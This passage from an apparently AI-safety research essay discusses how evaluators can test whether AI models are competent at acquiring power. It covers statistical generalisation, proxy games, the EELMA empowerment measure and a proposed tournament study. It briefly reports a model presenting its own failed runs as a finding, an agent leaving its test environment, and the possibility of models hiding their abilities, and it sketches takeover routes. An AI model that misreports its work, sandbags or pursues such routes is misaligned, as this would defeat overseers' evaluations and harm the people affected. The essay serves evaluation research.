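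The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It lists capabilities separately from propensities and classes power-seeking as a propensity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to show how the company follows the code, defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition also covers autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

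None of these categories is skill at acquiring power itself, though companies may run broader tests that their frameworks don't mention. Sabotage and loss of control would usually require some of the same skill, but both categories describe ways things go wrong. An AI system that was exceptionally good at making money, winning allies and gaining positions of influence lawfully, at its owner's request, would not obviously meet either definition.

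## What general power competence would change in capability evaluations

No evaluator can test every way of gaining power, so a judgment that a model is safe always covers some untested settings. How much evaluators can learn about those settings from the tested ones depends on the model share.

### Predicting an untested setting

Suppose evaluators give many models the same n tests and average each model's scores. If r is the model share for a single setting, the correlation between those averages and the models' scores in one untested setting is

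correlation = √( r × nr / (1 + (n − 1)r) )

The fraction is the reliability of the average, which rises with n because the peculiarities of individual tests cancel out. The r in front is the reliability of the untested setting, which has peculiarities of its own and nothing to cancel them. With five tests, an r of 0.2 gives √(0.2 × 1/1.8), or 0.33, and an r of 0.6 gives √(0.6 × 3/3.4), or 0.73. (Park, Arvey and Tong's figure for women's leadership roles was 0.20, and the share in the invented betting games was 0.61 without the weakest model.)

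| Number of tests | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Unlimited | 0.45 | 0.77 |

More tests of the same sort soon stop helping, because the correlation can never exceed the square root of r.

Suppose a model counts as dangerous in the untested setting if it scores at least 1.5 standard deviations above average there. If scores follow a normal distribution, about one model in 15 is dangerous. Suppose also that a new model scores one standard deviation below average on the five tests. If r is 0.6, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1 in 1,700, and the evaluator could reasonably skip an expensive direct test. If r is 0.2, the chance falls only to about 1 in 39, so the direct test is still worth running.

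High scores are less conclusive. A model two standard deviations above average on the five tests has a 47 percent chance of being dangerous in the untested setting if r is 0.6, and a 19 percent chance if r is 0.2. Both figures are high enough to justify testing directly, but too low to justify announcing that the model is dangerous.

The formula also predicts only how a model compares with other models. If a new generation is better at everything, its weakest model may be more dangerous than last year's best. Evaluators would need to tie the scores to a fixed level of ability by running at least a few models through the dangerous setting itself.

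### When skill carries over only to similar settings

The calculation assumes that the untested setting resembles a random draw from the kind of setting tested. If the tests were five card games, it can support conclusions about other card games but not about elections.

Suppose that a general skill accounts for 20 percent of the variation in results, skill at one kind of setting (such as haggling over prices) for 40 percent, and skill at one particular setting for the remaining 40 percent. Results would then correlate at 0.6 between two settings of the same kind and at 0.2 between two of different kinds. An evaluator who ran five tests of one kind would calculate a model share of 60 percent and expect the combined score to correlate at 0.73 with results in any new setting. That would be right for another setting of the same kind, but the correlation would be only 0.24 for a setting of a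 different kind.

| Five tests | Correlation with a new setting of a tested kind | Correlation with a setting of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| All of one kind | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Each of a different kind | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Tests spread over five kinds of setting are less accurate for any one kind than tests concentrated on it, but somewhat more accurate for an unfamiliar kind. An evaluator who knows roughly where a model will work should concentrate the tests there, unless the main worry is that the model will end up somewhere unexpected, in which case the tests should be spread out.

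The SocialRL bargaining agents fit this mixed picture fairly well, since practice at one kind of price bargaining helped with the other kind and hardly anywhere else. If skill transfers this way, evaluators need to know which settings it transfers between, and they can't reliably tell from descriptions of the settings alone.

### Harmless stand-ins

If power competence is general, evaluators could use harmless proxy tests. They could have a model play invented board games and compete in simulated markets to find out whether it could take over a company's computers or rig an election. Nobody would have to build a realistic attack, and criminals would gain nothing from a leaked test. A model might also have less reason to hide its ability in a board game than in a test obviously about cyberattacks.

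A useful proxy would have to predict the dangerous ability better than a general benchmark score does. Otherwise, evaluators could look up the model's mathematics and coding results instead.

A proxy would also stop working if developers trained models on it. A model trained on the board games could score much higher without becoming more dangerous, just as the SocialRL agents improved mainly at the negotiations they had practised. The correlation might then disappear, even though it had been real among models that had never seen the games. This is a practical reason to use games that software can generate anew for every test.

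### Modest scores that add up

Official frameworks sort dangerous abilities by the harm they could cause, and a model can stay below the threshold in every category. Suppose the threshold is two standard deviations above average and a model scores 1.5 in five categories. If the correlation between categories (r) is 0.6, one score of 1.5 predicts a score of 0.9 in an untested category, while five such scores predict 1.3. If r is 0.2, the predictions are 0.3 and 0.8. Several near misses are therefore stronger evidence of ability in an untested category than one is, and they are most worrying if the skill is general.

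The model share also affects how often dangerous abilities occur together. Suppose half of all models are good enough at each of three abilities: raising money, breaking into computers and winning allies. The table shows how many would have all three or at least one, again assuming normal distributions. The last column shows the result if developers had removed the ability to break into computers from every model.

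| Model share | All three abilities | At least one | At least one after the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 83% | 72% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 72% | 65% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a takeover requires all three abilities, a general skill makes a model much more likely to be capable of it. But if any single ability is enough, local skills are the greater worry, because far more models would then have at least one of the three. Whether a general skill increases risk therefore depends on the plan, and anyone who argues that it does should say what sort of plan they have in mind.

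Removing one ability protects less as the model share rises. If the three skills are unrelated, removal leaves an extra 12.5 percent of models with no route to power. If they are the same skill, removal makes no difference, because every model that could break into computers can also raise money and win allies. The actual protection may be smaller than the table shows, because the table treats the remaining abilities as fixed, while an agent that can no longer break into a network might bribe someone for the password. Removal works best against a plan that needs the missing ability and has no substitute for it, whatever the model share.

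### Testing each route separately

If skill at acquiring power is specific to each setting, an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can win an election has to test it in something very like an election. If the model doesn't show the skill there, that result applies only to that kind of setting.

Suppose a model fails at all ten routes to power that evaluators tested, and there are twenty more that nobody tested. If each untested route has an independent 2 percent chance of being open to the model, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent. The ten failures don't lower that chance. In practice, evaluators couldn't calculate this figure because they don't know how many untested routes there are. They could honestly report only that the model failed in these ten settings, with this harness and this much effort.

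Local skills would make retesting easier, however. A developer who trained a model to bargain over supply contracts would mainly need to repeat the bargaining tests. If the skill were general, a big enough improvement in any strategic setting would be a reason to repeat all the tests.

### Empowerment as a general measure

If evaluators could measure an agent's control over the future directly, they might not need to choose a list of settings. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) proposes EELMA, a method that estimates empowerment from records of what an agent observed and did.

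The version of empowerment that Ji and colleagues used is a maximum over everything an agent could do. EELMA estimates effective empowerment, which depends on what the agent actually does. It is the average, over the situations the agent meets and the actions it takes, of

log₂ [ P(future | situation, action) / P(future | situation) ]

Suppose an agent is equally likely to click any of four links, and each leads to a different web page. Each page has a probability of 1/4 before we know which link the agent clicked and 1 afterwards. The ratio is 4, so the agent has 2 bits of effective empowerment. If all four links lead to the same error page, the ratio is 1 and the agent has none.

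In a small game, researchers can estimate these probabilities by counting. Counting fails with ordinary text, because two sentences that describe the same position in different words would count as two different situations. EELMA gets around this in three steps:

1. A language model converts each observation and action into a short list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
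2. A second program learns to pick out what the agent really observed some steps later from a batch that also contains observations from other records. It does this once from the current observation alone, and once from the observation and the action together.
3. The average difference between the program's two sets of scores is the estimate, because it reflects how much knowing the action helps.

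Song and colleagues checked the method on two small games where they could calculate the true values, and found that the estimates had rank correlations of .80 to .94 with them. Rewording the observations did little harm.

An agent that always takes the same action in the same situation has zero effective empowerment, even if the action is a good one, because knowing the action adds no information about what happens next. The researchers therefore gave the agents many different goals, so that they would act differently in the same situation. EELMA is not given those goals, but the score still depends on them.

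### Does empowerment add anything to general capability?

The main realistic test used WebArena, a set of imitation websites on which agents do tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. The test covered four models in four domains. In three of the domains, effective empowerment correlated with task performance at .83 to .94, but with only four models, two unrelated rankings will correlate at .8 or more one time in six. The fourth domain, shopping, showed no clear relationship. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was .39, which could easily be chance.

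Empowerment did at least predict performance better than simple measures of variety, such as how many different pages an agent visited. Those measures had correlations with performance between −.38 and .16.

Some of the failures came from agents that affected their surroundings without achieving much. On a customer-service test in which all the models did very badly, smaller models made many kinds of invalid request and got back many kinds of error message, which EELMA counted as control. On the imitation of Reddit, a discussion site, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment for outside sites in 41 percent of its attempts, mostly to visit the real Reddit. It did badly at the tasks but got a high empowerment score, which Song and colleagues regard as inflated. A safety evaluator might still want the measure to flag an agent that leaves its test environment, although Qwen seems to have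 done so out of confusion rather than ambition.

In the experiment most relevant to power, the researchers removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so agents had to find the username and password on another page and enter them. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini never succeeded. EELMA, which had not been told that logging in mattered, estimated an average empowerment of 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 bits for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure is partly estimation error.

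EELMA might therefore help monitor agents by flagging moments when they gain access to something, but it can't be used to determine whether they were supposed to. In this case they were, since the job required it and the instructions included the address of the password page.

None of this shows that empowerment measures anything beyond general capability. The researchers hypothesize that it will serve as a proxy for general capability, and most of the evidence supports this. Stronger models tended to score higher, as did agents with more memory. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut average empowerment in one small game from 0.19 bits to 0.01. The researchers didn't test whether empowerment still predicted success among equally capable models.

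That comparison could change the picture a great deal. Suppose empowerment and general capability each correlate at .8 with success at gaining control, and at .9 with each other. The correlation between empowerment and success among models of equal capability would then be

(0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.9²)) ≈ 0.31

Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also doesn't capture indirect influence over what other agents believe and decide. This gap matters more for power than for web browsing. They add that several poor job offers can be worth less in a salary negotiation than one good one. An agent that persuaded one minister to sign a decree might score lower than one that could turn a thousand lamps on and off.

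### Equal on the index, far apart at work

Two results from November 2026 show how badly extrapolation can fail, even between tests of ordinary ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. An evaluator who knew only this might expect the two models to be equally good at most jobs.

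*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six models, including these two, did on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the previous versions, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had index scores of 166 and 164, and that both averaged 65 percent on the work tasks in October. If the two rounds of grading are comparable, both companies' models then improved on the index, but only Anthropic's improved on the work tasks.

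Part of the explanation may be that one score combines different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* points out that GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering. But a gap like this shouldn't be very surprising even if the index is a good predictor, because a tie on one test is weak evidence of a tie on another. Suppose index scores and work scores correlate at 0.73 over all models. Two models with identical index scores would still differ by an average of 0.77 standard deviations at work, compared with 1.13 for two models picked at random.

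The scoring rule can also mislead. A score of 65 percent means that the output met 65 percent of the requirements, but Hong and colleagues stress that the task is still a failure, because an employee would have to correct work of that quality. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Scores for dangerous abilities can mislead in the same way. A model that completes 65 percent of the steps in a plan to seize control still fails, but the next version may need to improve at only one step to succeed.

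### Right once or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of each question.

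The difference was far larger for some other models. Twelve representative models scored 98.5 to 100 percent when one success in a group of related attempts was enough, but 18.6 to 92.4 percent when every attempt had to succeed. These twelve would have looked practically identical on a test of whether a model can ever do something.

How an evaluation should score an agent's ability to gain power depends on whether the agent can fail and try again. An agent that sends fraudulent invoices to ten thousand companies needs only a few to pay, so its best performance matters most. An agent plotting to replace a party leader may lose its chance after one indiscreet message, so its reliability matters more. Capability evaluations that allow many attempts are appropriate for the first agent but could greatly overestimate the second.

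The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on everyday questions, because it used only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the errors, so an agent that works only with text might do much better. Reliability on easy questions also does not guarantee success at work. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistent score, but it was the model that trailed by 17 points on Epoch AI's tasks.

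### A study to estimate the model share

Researchers could estimate the model share for power competence with a tournament like *GENSTRAT* that covers a far wider range of settings. It might use eight kinds of setting, with three versions of each.

| Kind of setting | What an agent can gain | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Competing shops | Money and customers | Estimate the share |
| Auctions | Scarce permits that others will need | Estimate the share |
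| Contract negotiations | Lasting rights to shared income | Estimate the share |
| Office careers | Posts with authority over other agents | Estimate the share |
| Groups with no appointed leader | Followers | Estimate the share |
| Board games with alliances | Territory | Estimate the share |
| Elections | Votes and the right to change rules | Held out |
| A sealed computer network | Permissions and processors | Held out |

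Every model would begin with the same money, tools, memory and harness, under a pseudonym and with no reputation. Each would face the same panel of opponents and take every starting position in turn. The researchers would instruct every model to gain as much control as the rules allow. They would report refusals separately, since a model that declines to compete may still have the skill.

The hardest part is scoring different kinds of power, such as votes and processors, on one scale. Even a small change in the scoring rule can change how models rank. When Shadarevian and colleagues ranked their models by deals won instead of chips won, the new ranking correlated only .77 with the original.

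One solution is to give each agent's final position, pseudonym and messages to the same standard player. The player would try to achieve each of twenty goals, drawn at random from a list the researchers fixed in advance. The agent's score would be the number of goals the player achieves from that position minus the number it achieves from the starting position. This measure treats power as the ability to bring about many outcomes. It separates getting power from using it well, because the same player uses every position. It would miss some personal influence, such as an ally's loyalty to one style of conversation. The choice of goals would still favour some forms of power over others, as Tarsney's example of the veto and the boost implies.

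The models would also take tests of mathematics, coding and following long instructions, and do control tasks of similar length without competitors. The researchers would calculate the model share before and after removing what these scores and the models' release dates predict. The unadjusted share is the right one for predicting danger, because an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can win an election doesn't need to know whether it would win through general intelligence or a special talent for politics. Researchers would use the adjusted share to find out whether such a talent exists.

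Running each model ten times in each setting would separate interaction from luck. With 40 models and 24 settings, the study would need 9,600 runs, so most settings would have to be much shorter than Vending-Bench. If the model share is 0.6 across all kinds of setting, the average score on the 18 tested settings should correlate at 0.76 with the score on a single held-out setting. If most of the skill belongs to particular kinds, as in the mixed example, the correlation should be 0.37. With 12 models, the study could easily fail to tell these cases apart, because the 95 percent intervals would run from about 0.33 to 0.93 and from −0.26 to 0.78. With 40, they would run from 0.59 to 0.87 and from 0.07 to 0.61. However, models from the same family tend to resemble one another, so 40 versions from four companies would provide much less evidence than 40 independent models.

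The researchers should publish their predictions for the held-out settings before running the tests, and keep those settings private afterwards. Otherwise developers could train on elections and computer networks too, and the next study would need new held-out settings.
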